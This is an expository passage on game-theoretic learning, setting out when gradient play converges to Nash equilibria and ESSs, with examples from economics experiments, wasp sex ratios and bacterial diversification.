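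A strict Nash equilibrium can be a saddle but cannot repel players in every direction. The diagonal entries of J are all negative, or its diagonal blocks are all negative definite when each player chooses several numbers. The eigenvalues of J therefore have a negative sum, so at least one has a negative real part. Apart from borderline cases, every strict equilibrium is an attractor or a saddle.

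To see how common saddles are, Mazumdar and colleagues generated linear-quadratic games, an engineering benchmark for several controllers acting on one system. Two players influence a state made up of two numbers. Each player's control signal is a linear combination of these numbers, with fixed coefficients that the player chooses. Each player's cost rises with the square of the state and of that player's control signal. For each setting of the costs, they drew 1,000 random rules for how the state changes when nobody acts, calculated a Nash equilibrium of each resulting game and checked its eigenvalues.

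In the worst setting, about 25% of the games had a saddle equilibrium. The lower end is unclear, because the paper gives a range of 0% to 25% but also says that every setting had at least 5%. These figures come from one small family of games in which most cost parameters were fixed, so they are not an estimate for games in general. The saddles are full Nash equilibria, where no deviation of any size is profitable, yet gradient play would almost surely fail to converge to them.

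*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, 2019) examines what happens when players don't converge to a Nash equilibrium. In linear quadratic games, the gradients are all zero only at Nash equilibria, so players who don't converge to one can't converge at all. In simulations, they settled into cycles, and their average strategies over a cycle were not a Nash equilibrium, so averaging can't be used to recover the equilibrium. The result applies to policy-gradient methods, in which a program adjusts its decision rule along the gradient of its own expected reward, because they are a form of gradient play.

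### Types of game

*Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, by Benjamin Chasnov and colleagues, classifies two-player games with one number per player by splitting J into four parts:

- m, the average of the two curvatures J₁₁ and J₂₂
- h, half the difference between them
- p, the average of the two interaction terms J₁₂ and J₂₁
- z, half the difference between them.

The eigenvalues are m ± √(h² + p² − z²), so a point is an attractor exactly when m < 0 and m² + z² > h² + p². Stability is therefore reduced by p, the part the players' interests have in common, and increased by z, the part that makes the players circle. The first of the three Jacobians above is unstable because p = 2 outweighs m = −1. The second is stable because z = 3 offsets the difference in curvature, h = 1.5.

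| Type of game | Condition | Does every strict equilibrium attract? | Is every attractor a Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential (players climb one landscape) | J₁₂ = J₂₁ | No | Yes |
| Zero-sum | J₁₂ = −J₂₁ | Yes | No |
| Equal curvature | J₁₁ = J₂₂ | No | Yes |
| Opposite curvature | J₁₁ = −J₂₂ | There are none | There are none; at best players circle |
| General | None | No | No |

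Here "attractor" means a point that passes the eigenvalue test, and "Nash equilibrium" includes local Nash equilibria. Two identical players playing the same strategy fall under both the first and third rows.

The players' adjustment speeds affect these types differently. Making player 1 k times as fast multiplies the first row of J by k, so the determinant keeps its sign and the trace becomes kJ₁₁ + J₂₂. If both curvatures are negative, the trace is negative for every k, so a strict equilibrium that attracts at one ratio of speeds attracts at every ratio, and a saddle remains a saddle. If only one curvature is negative, some ratio makes the trace positive, and an attractor of this type loses its stability. When each player's strategy is a single number, an attractor whose stability depends on the players' speeds therefore cannot be a strict equilibrium.

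This rule fails when players have several numbers each. Suppose player 1 controls the first two numbers and player 2 the third, with

J = [[−1, 0, −1], [0, −3, 4], [2, 2, −1]].

Both players are at strict payoff maxima, and gradient play returns to the equilibrium when they move at the same speed, but not when player 2 moves twice as fast. Chasnov and colleagues' companion paper, also titled *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, shows that strict equilibria of zero-sum games are an exception and attract at every ratio of speeds, however many numbers the players control. Unequal speeds can also help. In one of its zero-sum examples, in which the players mostly circled, they converged fastest when one moved about 28 times as fast as the other.

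### Convergence from every starting point

The eigenvalue test covers only players who start near an equilibrium. Rosen found a condition that covers every starting point. Let gᵢ(x) be player i's gradient when the players' numbers are x. The condition is that, for some positive weights rᵢ and any two different points x and y,

Σ rᵢ[gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)](xᵢ − yᵢ) < 0.

Let y be an equilibrium x*. If x* lies inside the interval, its gradients are zero, so the condition becomes Σ rᵢgᵢ(x)(xᵢ − xᵢ*) < 0. Under gradient play, this sum is half the rate at which the weighted squared distance Σ rᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)² changes, so the players always get closer to x*. The argument also works for an equilibrium at the end of an interval, where any nonzero gradient points outwards. There can be only one such equilibrium, since players at a second one would have to move towards the first.

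To check the condition, multiply each row of J by that player's weight and replace the two off-diagonal entries with their average. If the resulting matrix has only negative eigenvalues at every point, the condition holds. Suppose

J = [[−1, 4], [−1, −1]]

everywhere. At a displacement of (1, 1) the gradients are 3 and −2, so the ordinary distance to the equilibrium grows at first. With weights of 1 and 4, however, the rows become [−1, 4] and [−4, −4]. The off-diagonal average is zero, both eigenvalues are negative, and the players converge from everywhere.

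The Cournot market meets the condition with equal weights for any number of firms, so gradient play leads to the equilibrium from any outputs at which the price is positive. With three firms, each ends up producing 3 units, which they could not deduce from each other's rationality alone. But the steps must get smaller as the number of firms grows, because each firm responds to all the others at once. With n firms, the step must be less than 2/(n + 1) times the gradient, so the multiplier must be below about 0.67 for two firms and 0.18 for ten.

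Rosen's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and many games fail it. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) discusses a contest for a prize worth 1, in which a player who spends x₁ against a rival's x₂ wins with probability x₁²/(x₁² + x₂²). At equilibrium, each player spends ½ and J = [[−2, 0], [0, −2]] (the paper prints −½ in place of −2), so players who start nearby converge to it. But against a rival who spends ½, a player's payoff is convex in its own spending below about 0.29, so Rosen's condition fails. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium don't determine how far away players can start and still reach it.

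### Equilibria that withstand errors

Payoffs and gradients are rarely known exactly. Lotidis and colleagues call an equilibrium robust if the same point remains a local equilibrium after any sufficiently small change to the players' gradients. They measure changes in gradients rather than payoffs because a tiny change in payoffs can destroy any equilibrium. For example, a dip of 0.001 in a payoff can reverse a player's incentive if the sides of the dip are steep enough.

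In the running example with a = −1 and b = 3, the equilibrium where both players choose 10 is robust. Each player has a gradient of +10 and can't choose a higher number, so changing the gradients by less than 10 leaves both at the end of the interval. The equilibrium at 0 with b = 1.5 is not robust, because adding 0.1x to each player's payoff moves it to 0.2. When a game changes slightly, there is usually still an equilibrium near a strict equilibrium inside the interval, but Lotidis and colleagues' definition of robustness requires that the equilibrium not move at all. They proved that only corners of the strategy set can satisfy this definition. When each player chooses one number, a robust equilibrium therefore has every player at an end of its interval, where moving inwards would reduce its payoff at a nonzero rate.

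They then studied a family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each player keeps a running total y of the gradients it has measured, each multiplied by a fixed step size. It then plays the strategy x that maximises yx − h(x), where h is a penalty function called the regulariser. If h(x) = ½x², the player plays y, or the nearest end of the interval if y lies outside it.

The running total helps when measurements are noisy. Suppose a player earns x, can choose any x from 0 to 1, and measures its gradient as 3 or −1 with equal probability. With a step size of 0.1, a player at 1 who adds each measurement to its current strategy falls to 0.9 half the time, however long it has been learning. A player who keeps a running total has accumulated about 10 after 100 steps, so a measurement of −1 lowers the total by only 0.1 and the player stays at 1.

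Lotidis and colleagues proved that players using any rule in this family converge to a robust equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if they start close enough to it and use small enough steps. This holds even if they observe only their own payoffs and have to estimate the gradients. The probability of converging exactly to an equilibrium inside the strategy set is zero as long as noise persists and the steps don't shrink. Players can still stay close to such an equilibrium, which may be good enough in practice.

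An equilibrium at a corner can also fail to be robust if a gradient there is zero, and whether play settles there can then depend on the regulariser, h. Lotidis and colleagues give an example with one player, who chooses x from 0 to 1 and earns −¾x^(4/3). The best choice is 0, where the gradient is zero. With noisy measurements, the player never settles at 0 if h(x) = x ln x, but always does if h(x) = −2√x.

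### Choosing which equilibrium attracts

When a game has several attracting equilibria, where players start determines which one they reach. Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games*, change which equilibria attract players without changing the payoffs. They multiply the list of players' gradients by a positive definite matrix before the players move. Equilibria inside the strategy set stay where they are because all the gradients there are zero, but their stability can change. Genetic correlations between traits have the same effect in evolution.

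Take J = [[−1, 4], [−1, −1]] again, which attracts gradient play from everywhere. Suppose each player now moves by four times its own gradient plus three times the other's. The matrix that governs the motion becomes

[[4, 3], [3, 4]] × [[−1, 4], [−1, −1]] = [[−7, 13], [−7, 8]].

Its trace is +1, so the equilibrium now repels. Mahesh and colleagues show that a suitable matrix can make an attracting equilibrium repel exactly when the symmetric part of J (J with J₁₂ and J₂₁ each replaced by their average) has at least one positive eigenvalue. No matrix can do this at a strict equilibrium of a zero-sum game or at an attractor of a potential game.

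If each player's strategy is a single number and players may only rescale their own steps, no rescaling can make an attracting strict equilibrium repel. To make it repel, the matrix has to mix the players' gradients, so players no longer simply follow their own interests. The method is therefore better suited to settings where a designer controls how all the players update, such as a program that computes equilibria, than to modeling independent competitors. The designer must also know the equilibria and their Jacobians in advance.

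Mahesh and colleagues tested the method on a stag hunt in which two hunters choose how strongly to commit to the joint hunt. Ordinary gradient play reached the equilibrium that was better for both from 36 of 81 starting points and the worse one from the other 45. All 81 runs reached the better equilibrium when the method used a matrix that varied across the strategy space, stabilising the better equilibrium and destabilising the worse one.

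Another test used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player controls five numbers, which set its tendency to cooperate in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Two equilibria attract gradient play. In each, one player cooperates more and earns 1.22, while the other earns 2.04. Gradient play reached each equilibrium from 60 of 120 starting points, while the modified rule reached the chosen one from all 120. Transforming only its own gradient was enough for each player here, because each controlled several numbers. The two equilibria are mirror images, so a rule that treats both players alike makes either both of them attract or neither. To select one, the designer has to decide which player will earn more.

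## What experiments with people and organisms show

Finding a population at an equilibrium rarely shows what brought it there. In a large population of firms that meet in random pairs in the Cournot market, an output of 4 is a Nash equilibrium, an ESS and the point the gradient leads to, so any of the three could explain why firms produce 4. To tell the explanations apart, we need either a situation where they predict different outcomes or evidence about how behaviour changes, such as its path over time or its response to a disturbance or new information.

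### What firms know about their rivals

In Cournot markets with only a few firms, the predictions differ. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) put four people in each market. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. Four firms produce 49.5 units in total if they maximise their joint profit and 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium. If they copy the most profitable firm, total output should approach the competitive level of 99.

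The experiment had 120 participants, mostly students, who played for 40 periods. In each period after the first, a player could change output only with a probability of two thirds. These random delays matter for the Nash prediction, because four firms that all jump to their best responses at once overshoot, while firms that adjust at different times converge. Each of the five treatments had six markets and gave players different information:

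| What players knew about demand and costs | What they saw of their rivals | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Total output | 82.6 |
| Everything | Each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 93.6 |
| Only that conditions were constant, the same for all, and that price fell with output | Each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Nothing | Each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |

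The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in what players saw of their rivals. Output stayed close to the Nash level when players could not see rivals' individual figures, and rose to between the Nash and competitive levels when they could. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). Output rose even though only 6 of the 24 players in the second row clearly moved towards the output of the most profitable firm, while 16 adjusted at least partly towards their best response.

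The other three rows are weaker evidence for copying. Players who had no information about their rivals could not copy anyone, but they also ended near the competitive level. In the last row, players lost money in almost every period. Copying the most profitable firm should have reduced their output, since the firm that sells the least loses the least when the price is below cost. Huck and colleagues suspected that these players did not understand the situation and added the treatment in the fourth row. The average there, 96.4, is close to 99, but it excludes one market in which a player produced almost the maximum for most of the last 20 periods.

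In another Cournot experiment, Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) found players rather reluctant to imitate. Across many experiments, though, the effect of information looks similar to the one in the first two rows. The meta-study *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* found that feedback about individual payoffs reduces cooperation both in markets and in games where players contribute to a common fund. It found no such effect in the first period, so players have to experience the feedback, not just expect it, before they cooperate less.

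### What happens after the first fifty periods

Copying was also temporary in small markets. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012) had 72 students play 1,200 four-second periods in markets of two or three firms. Players saw everyone's outputs and profits but did not know the payoff function, and they got new partners every 400 periods. Buyers always spent 120 in total, so the firms earned most when each produced the minimum of 0.1.

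| Firms | Joint maximum | Nash | Competitive | Median output, periods 1–50 | Periods 401–800 | Periods 801–1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 4.54 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Three | 0.1 | 2.67 | 4 | 3.46 | 2.74 | 2.08 |

If the experiment had stopped after 50 periods, as earlier ones did, it would have supported the prediction that copying leads towards the competitive output. But output then fell, and in the two-firm markets it fell past the Nash level without levelling off. The median over the first 400 periods in those markets was 3.17, which looks like a Nash equilibrium but comes from the middle of a long decline.

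Friedman and colleagues estimated how players changed their outputs from one period to the next. In the first 50 periods of two-firm markets, players closed about 59% of the gap to the highest output, and the average output had almost no separate effect. In the last 50 periods, the first estimate fell to 10%, no longer clearly different from zero, while players closed about 32% of the gap to their rival's output whether it was higher or lower. This matching helps to sustain collusion, because when one firm raises its output, its rival soon does too. Players also tended to repeat a change that had raised their profit and reverse one that had lowered it. If two firms cut output together, both profits rise, so both tend to cut again.

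The players do not seem to have reached collusion by analysing the game. In a paid quiz afterwards, most knew that a firm could gain by deviating from full collusion, but very few knew that the Nash output was the best response to itself. Cooperation often broke down in the last few periods before a change of partners, which fits with most players knowing that they could gain by deviating.

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), also in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with six two-firm markets and six four-firm markets, using the linear demand of the 1997 study and keeping the same partners throughout. In the last 400 periods, firms in two-firm markets produced 29.3 on average, between the joint maximum of 24.75 and the Nash output of 33. Hardly any of these markets were close to the average, since three sustained collusion and the other three settled near the Nash output.

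Four-firm markets never became permanently collusive. Each firm produced 22.2 on average over the same periods, between the Nash output of 19.8 and the competitive output of 24.75, and three of the six markets stayed near the competitive level. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* found no direct effect of the number of firms on average output when the payoffs at the main outcomes and the incentives to collude were held constant, so larger markets may be more competitive because each firm has less to gain from colluding.

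### Showing players their payoff curve

In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) had 36 pairs of players choose numbers between 0.1 and 6 for 600 periods. The game had the same Nash, cooperative and competitive outcomes as the two-firm market above. All players saw their own and their partner's choices and payoffs. The only difference between the pairs was that half also saw a curve of what every other choice would have earned them, given their partner's choice. The curve showed them their best response and their payoff gradient.

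| | Average choice, periods 1–25 | Periods 26–300 | Periods 301–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the curve | 3.65 | 2.22 | 1.23 |
| With the curve | 3.37 | 2.93 | 2.62 |

Players without the curve first chose numbers above the Nash level of 3 and then moved well below it. Those with the curve stayed close to 3, and their average in the last 300 periods was not statistically different from it. Their median earnings over those periods were 6.01 euros, almost exactly the 6 euros they would have earned by always playing Nash, while players without the curve earned 9.56. The two groups differed only in whether they saw the curve, so this is good evidence that knowing one's own best response keeps play near the Nash equilibrium. Individual choices still varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the result does not show that every pair settled there.

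### Contributions in Honduran villages

In the branching models of earlier sections, populations split into high and low contributors. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, think that people do too. They ran a contribution game with 2,591 adults in 134 villages in western Honduras. In each of ten rounds, each member of an anonymous group of five received 12 lempiras and chose how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally. A player therefore got back only 0.4 lempiras for each lempira contributed, so players who cared only about money would give nothing, although the group earned most if everyone gave everything.

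Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, so behaviour stayed far from the prediction for purely selfish players. The variance rose by nearly a quarter, and after the third round the distribution had two visible peaks. Of the players who started above the first-round average, 69% were still above it in the last round, and 82% of those who started below it were still below. About a quarter of all players ended on the opposite side of that average from where they started, mostly because they reduced their contributions.

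To explain the split, Papamichalis and colleagues used a model in which a player who contributes c has the payoff

money earned + d√c − h·exp(−k(c − m)²),

where m is the average that the other members gave in the previous round. The second term is the satisfaction of giving. The third is a dislike of giving the same amount as everyone else, and it is strongest when c equals m.

In a uniform population, c and m are equal and the slope of the third term is zero. The gradient is then −0.6 + d/(2√c), which is zero at c = (d/1.2)². For example, if d is 2.88, this point is 5.76 lempiras. Without the third term, π₁₁ is about −0.05 there, so the point is continuously stable and the population does not split. The third term adds 2kh to π₁₁, so the point becomes a branching point if 2kh is more than about 0.05.

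The possibility of branching therefore comes entirely from the assumed dislike of matching others. The experiment did not measure this dislike. Papamichalis and colleagues set its strength from how widely contributions were spread, so the spread can't also serve as independent evidence for the model. One of their other results even suggests the opposite preference. They estimate that when the rest of a group gives 1 lempira more, a player gives about 1 lempira more in the next round. In the model, a rise in others' contributions near the branching point makes a player less inclined to give more. (A simpler regression in the same study found almost no response to others' contributions.)

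They also found that people who gave less than about 5.75 lempiras tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more than this tended to give less. Contributions therefore tended to move towards 5.75 from both sides, as expected at an attractor, although they call it a tipping point. This pattern would be consistent with the first stage of branching, but it would also appear if each person's contributions varied at random around a personal average, because an unusually high contribution is usually followed by a lower one.

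The players also differed from the start, whereas branching begins with a nearly uniform population. In the first round, 165 people gave nothing and more than 200 gave everything. These initial differences could also explain why villages usually finish with high contributions if at least 60% of players start above 5.75. Most people keep doing what they did before, so a village with many generous players in the first round will tend to have many in the tenth, even if nobody influences anybody else. The players also saw results only for their own group of five, not for their village. A more direct test of branching would start groups at nearly equal contributions and see whether they split.

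### Sex ratios in wasps

Biologists have tested ESS predictions most thoroughly on sex ratios. The parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs on fly pupae. *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* describes how the males, which cannot fly, compete for mates where they emerge, while the females usually mate once and then leave. If only one mother has laid eggs on a patch, her sons compete only with each other, so she gains little from having more than a few sons.

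Suppose n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs on a patch. A mother with a fraction s of sons, among others with a fraction r, has a payoff proportional to

(1 − s) + [s/(s + (n − 1)r)] × [(1 − s) + (n − 1)(1 − r)].

The first term counts her daughters. The second is her sons' share of the matings times the number of daughters on the patch. Setting the derivative in s to zero and then putting s = r gives

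r = (n − 1)/(2n).

W. D. Hamilton derived this "unbeatable" sex ratio in 1967. For a single mother it is zero sons, which in practice means just enough to fertilise her daughters. It is 25% sons for two mothers and 37.5% for four, and it approaches 50% as the number of mothers grows.

Fig wasps, which lay their eggs inside figs, come close to these figures. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical values of about 10% sons with one mother, 25% with two and 40% with four. Inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons, so the match is less exact than it looks. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* gives a version of the formula that allows for this, which predicts about 21% for two mothers and 35% for four.

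When two mothers share a patch, a ratio near 25% sons indicates that selection depends on how mothers do across many patches, not only against their neighbours. If one mother produces 35% sons and her neighbour 25%, the first has a payoff of 1.47 and the neighbour 1.33. But each mother has 1.5 on patches where both produce 25%, so the mother with more sons does better than her neighbour but worse than the population as a whole. If wasps competed only with the other mother on their patch, the fraction of sons would rise to 50%, just as copying raises output in a market with two firms. A ratio near 25% can't distinguish an ESS from a Nash equilibrium, because 25% is also each mother's best response to 25%.

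The formula also doesn't explain how a wasp produces the right ratio. Fig wasps lay most of their male eggs first and lay fewer eggs when more females are present, so the fraction of sons rises with the number of females, and no wasp needs to count her rivals. In *Nasonia*, according to *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*, females respond mainly to eggs that others have already laid and less to the other females themselves. Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues used genetic markers to identify mothers in the wild (*Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*). A mother's sex ratio varied with her share of the eggs on each host, and the number of females on the patch had no direct effect.

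A stronger test is to measure the fitness of individuals that deviate from the usual behavior. The prediction failed this test in *Melittobia* wasps, whose females produce only 1–5% sons, however many of them share a patch. *Inexplicably female biased sex ratios in Melittobia wasps* found that in one species, females that produced 10% or 20% sons had higher fitness than those with the usual ratio. Under those conditions, mutants that produce more sons should invade, so the usual ratio was not an ESS.

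Keio University's *Mystery Solved of Wasps That Barely Produce Males* (2021) reports an explanation by Jun Abe and colleagues, based on wild wasps. Females that stay where they were born lay eggs alongside relatives, so their sons compete with related males and extra sons bring little benefit, even when more mothers are present. Females that have flown elsewhere share patches with unrelated wasps, so they produce more sons when there are more mothers. Laboratory wasps never disperse, so they behave like those that stay. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, adds that such wasps produced the same sex ratios alongside sisters as alongside unrelated females, which suggests that they respond to whether they have dispersed and do not recognise kin.

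On this account, the payoff function was wrong because it treated all mothers on a patch as unrelated. A defender of ESS theory could explain away any failure by revising the payoff function, so it matters that the new account also makes a claim about dispersing females that observations could have contradicted. Other exceptions may need different explanations. Groups of mothers also produce very few sons in wasps of the genus *Sclerodermus*. In *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023) propose that dominant females in these groups suppress the production of sons by others.

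### A split in laboratory bacteria

In *Experimental Evidence for Sympatric Ecological Diversification Due to Frequency-Dependent Competition in Escherichia coli* (2004), Friesen, Saxer, Travisano and Doebeli started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one genetically uniform strain and fed them a mixture of glucose and acetate. After about 1,000 generations, colony size varied within all 12 populations, and five had clearly split into two types. Both types used glucose first and then switched to acetate, but one grew better on glucose and the other on acetate.

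Friesen and colleagues then changed the proportions of the two types. Each type had an advantage when it was rare, so selection maintained both. This rules out the possibility that one type was replacing the other. Their mathematical model showed that evolutionary branching could produce such a split.

Herron and Doebeli (2013), in *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli*, traced the genetic changes in three populations using samples frozen during the experiment. Many of the same genes had changed in different populations, sometimes at the same position in the DNA. The order of the changes suggested that one type had altered the environment in a way that let the other invade.

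These experiments show that the two types arose from one and that each can invade the other. They do not show whether the population first moved by small steps to a fitness minimum, as the theory of branching assumes. A single mutation can greatly change a bacterium's metabolism, and two very different types can coexist even where small mutations would not split a population. One could check this by reviving bacteria frozen just before the split and testing whether mutants slightly better at using glucose and mutants slightly better at using acetate can both invade them.

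## Whether an equilibrium test can replace a model of change

A dynamical analysis needs a rule for how strategies change, but in many applications nobody knows that rule in detail. Some researchers therefore consider it an advantage that the Nash and ESS tests do not need one. Others argue that the tests miss important outcomes and that a list of equilibria does not show which strategies players end up using.

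### What a test can do without a rule

Biologists who follow Maynard Smith's 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games* often look for a game's ESSs without modelling inheritance or population growth. They have a good reason to do this when the game has finitely many strategies, because one test can replace many calculations. Even critics such as Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, accept that an ESS in such a game attracts nearby populations under the replicator equation and a wider class of rules.

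With continuous strategies, passing the ESS test is not enough to establish stability, as the running example π(x, y) = ax² + bxy shows when a = −1 and b = 3. *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023) proposes a stronger test that still uses only payoffs. Players switch one at a time from the candidate strategy to a nearby alternative, and each switch changes the mover's payoff. The candidate is stable if the sum of these changes, averaged over all the orders in which the players could move, is negative for every nearby alternative.

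Suppose a = −1 and two players move from 0 to 1, one after the other. The first mover loses 1. If b = 3, the second gains 2, so the total is +1 and the equilibrium at 0 fails the test. If b = 1.5, the second gains only 0.5, so the total is −0.5. The equilibrium passes the test for all moves when b is between −2 and 2, which is also when gradient play returns two players to 0.

For a single population, the test averages a mutant's payoff advantage over a resident when the opponent is a resident and when it is a mutant. In the running example this average is x²(a + b/2), which is negative when 2a + b is negative. Milchtaich shows that, borderline cases aside, an equilibrium strategy that is a single number passes exactly when it is continuously stable. In two-player matrix games with mixed strategies, the strategies that pass are the ESSs.

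The test also applies to a question that doesn't involve change over time, which is whether players do better when they care about each other's payoffs. If y is added to the payoff, each player benefits when the other chooses a higher number. Suppose each player also gives the opponent's payoff a tenth of the weight of their own. With a = −1 and b = 1.5, the equilibrium moves from 0 to 0.29 and each player's own payoff rises from 0 to 0.33. With b = 3, the equilibrium moves to −0.08 and the payoff falls to −0.07, so caring about each other makes both players worse off. Milchtaich shows that this cannot happen when the equilibria involved pass the test.

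But one test cannot cover every rule of change. Passing guarantees that gradient play returns to an equilibrium inside the interval when each player has one number, however fast each player moves. It guarantees nothing if players take turns to jump to their best responses. Suppose

u₁ = −½x₁² + 3x₁x₂ and u₂ = −½x₂² − 2x₁x₂.

The equilibrium at (0, 0) passes the equilibrium test, and gradient play returns to it. But if the players take turns choosing best responses, starting with player 1 at 1, player 2 moves to −2, player 1 then moves to −6, and the jumps keep growing.

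The test also depends on two strong assumptions, which Milchtaich (2020) states in *Static Stability in Games*. The first is that players sometimes make moves that lower their own payoffs, as the first mover did above. The second is that payoffs are comparable between players. For example, if player 1's payoff is −½x₁² + 4x₁x₂ and player 2's is −½x₂² + 0.1x₁x₂, the equilibrium at (0, 0) fails the test, but it passes if we divide player 1's payoff by 40. This rescaling changes neither player's best responses, so it cannot affect a Nash equilibrium. Payoffs may be comparable in the required sense if they are profits in a common currency, but may not be if they measure how well each person's preferences are satisfied.

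### Stable outcomes that are not ESSs

Huttegger and Zollman object more to treating a game's ESSs as the complete list of its possible evolutionary outcomes than to the ESS itself. They found this practice in much of the biological literature, although few biologists defend it explicitly.

The main example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised to study honest signals between relatives. One animal is either needy or healthy and can send a signal that reduces its own chance of survival. The other sees whether the first has signalled and can give it a resource, which reduces the giver's chance of survival. Each animal's payoff is its own chance of survival plus a fraction k of its relative's, where k is their relatedness.

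Let k = 0.5, and suppose a fifth of potential signallers are needy. The resource raises a needy animal's survival chance by 0.8 and a healthy animal's by 0.5, and giving it away lowers the donor's by 0.3. After subtracting k times the donor's loss, receiving the resource is worth 0.65 to a needy animal and 0.35 to a healthy one. If signalling lowers the signaller's survival chance by between 0.35 and 0.65, only needy animals gain by it. Honest signalling is then an ESS, which in a game with distinct roles means a strict Nash equilibrium.

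At a signal cost of 0.4, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody signals and nobody gives. It cannot be an ESS, because when no signals arrive, donors who would respond to one do exactly as well as donors who would not. Silence remains an equilibrium as long as no more than 62% of donors would respond. Under the replicator equation, almost all populations that start near these silent equilibria settle on one of them.

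If the signal costs only 0.1, honest signalling is no longer an equilibrium because healthy animals gain by signalling too. Instead, there is an equilibrium in which all the needy animals and half the healthy ones signal, and donors respond to 29% of signals. This mixture is not an ESS either, but Huttegger and Zollman report that nearby populations spiral towards it.

In their simulations, when the relatives' interests conflicted significantly, most starting populations ended near silence and relatively few reached the honest ESS. Where the partly honest mixture existed, it attracted more starting populations than the ESS did in comparable cases. Someone looking only for ESSs would have found the honest outcome, which evolution seldom reached, and missed the other two.

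Reinhard Selten's chain-store game has the same structure. A newcomer decides whether to enter a market, and if it enters, the incumbent either fights or shares the market. Suppose the newcomer earns 1 by staying out, 2 if the incumbent shares and 0 if it fights. Fighting hurts the incumbent, so economists traditionally dismiss the threat to fight as not credible. But if most incumbents in a population would fight, newcomers do better by staying out, and once they all stay out, selection no longer acts against the readiness to fight. Huttegger and Zollman expect many games with successive moves to have such outcomes, because early choices often prevent later ones from being reached.

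Defenders of the ESS can reply that Maynard Smith cautioned against relying on ESSs in every case, so the criticism applies to how the concept is used rather than to its definition. The simulations also depend on the replicator equation, and Huttegger and Zollman say it is unclear what would happen in finite or structured populations. In a finite population, chance could slowly raise the share of donors who would respond to a signal. Once that share passed 62%, needy animals would gain by signalling, so silence may be less durable than it is under the replicator equation. But this argument about chance does not work for the partly honest mixture, where donors regularly receive signals and selection acts on their responses.

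A defender could also relax the test to allow mutants that tie with the residents, which biologists call neutral stability. Silence passes this version. But when all strategies always earn the same payoff, every state passes, even though the population drifts. Some states that are stable under the replicator equation also fail this version. Neither version shows how many starting populations reach each outcome, because both consider only a population already at the outcome.

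### Players who reason instead of learning

Economists can respond that Nash equilibrium describes rational players, so the failures of animals or simple learning programs aren't evidence against it. This defence depends on what the players know. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) cites a 1995 observation by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger. If every player is rational, knows its own payoff function and knows which strategies the others are using, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the others. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs.

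The demanding condition is that each player knows what the others are doing, which rationality alone often does not ensure. In the running example with a = −1, b = 3 and strategies from −10 to 10, each player could expect the other to choose 10 or −10. If player 1 expects 10 and player 2 expects −10, they rationally choose 10 and −10 respectively, and each loses 400. If they had shared either expectation, each would have earned 200. The observation thus explains why players with correct expectations are in equilibrium, but not how they come to have those expectations. They might acquire them through repeated play, but that again raises the question of how behaviour changes.

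### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell asked whether any rule of adjustment leads to equilibrium in every game. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's movement depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Gradient play is uncoupled, and so are rules that move players towards their best responses.

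Their theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time, under which players remember nothing except the current state. It does not assume that players try to raise their payoffs. To make the task as easy as possible, Hart and Mas-Colell considered only games with exactly one equilibrium, and still found that no uncoupled rule always leads to it. (They required the return from small displacements to be robust, with all eigenvalues at the equilibrium having negative real parts.)

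In their example with continuous strategies, two players each pick a point in a disc. Near the centre, each player's best response is twice the other's position. Further out, the best response is also rotated, so that the centre is the only equilibrium. The example needs a disc because on an interval, best-response curves with a slope of 2 at one crossing would have to cross again, at another equilibrium.

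Suppose player 2 is at a point y near the centre, so player 1's best response is 2y. As far as player 1 knows, player 2 may want to stay at y whatever player 1 does. The only equilibrium would then have player 1 at 2y and player 2 at y, so a rule that always leads to equilibrium must bring player 1 to 2y and keep it there. Player 1 has the same information in the original game, so an uncoupled rule must move it in the same way. The same argument applies to player 2. If both players are at the same point, 0.1 from the centre, each would therefore head for a point 0.2 from the centre, away from the equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that every rule covered by the theorem makes the centre unstable in this game.

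In a second example, the strategies are probabilities instead of points in a disc. Three players in a circle have two actions each, and each wants to choose a different action from the next player. By similar reasoning, the Jacobian at the only equilibrium has zeros along its diagonal, so its eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts.

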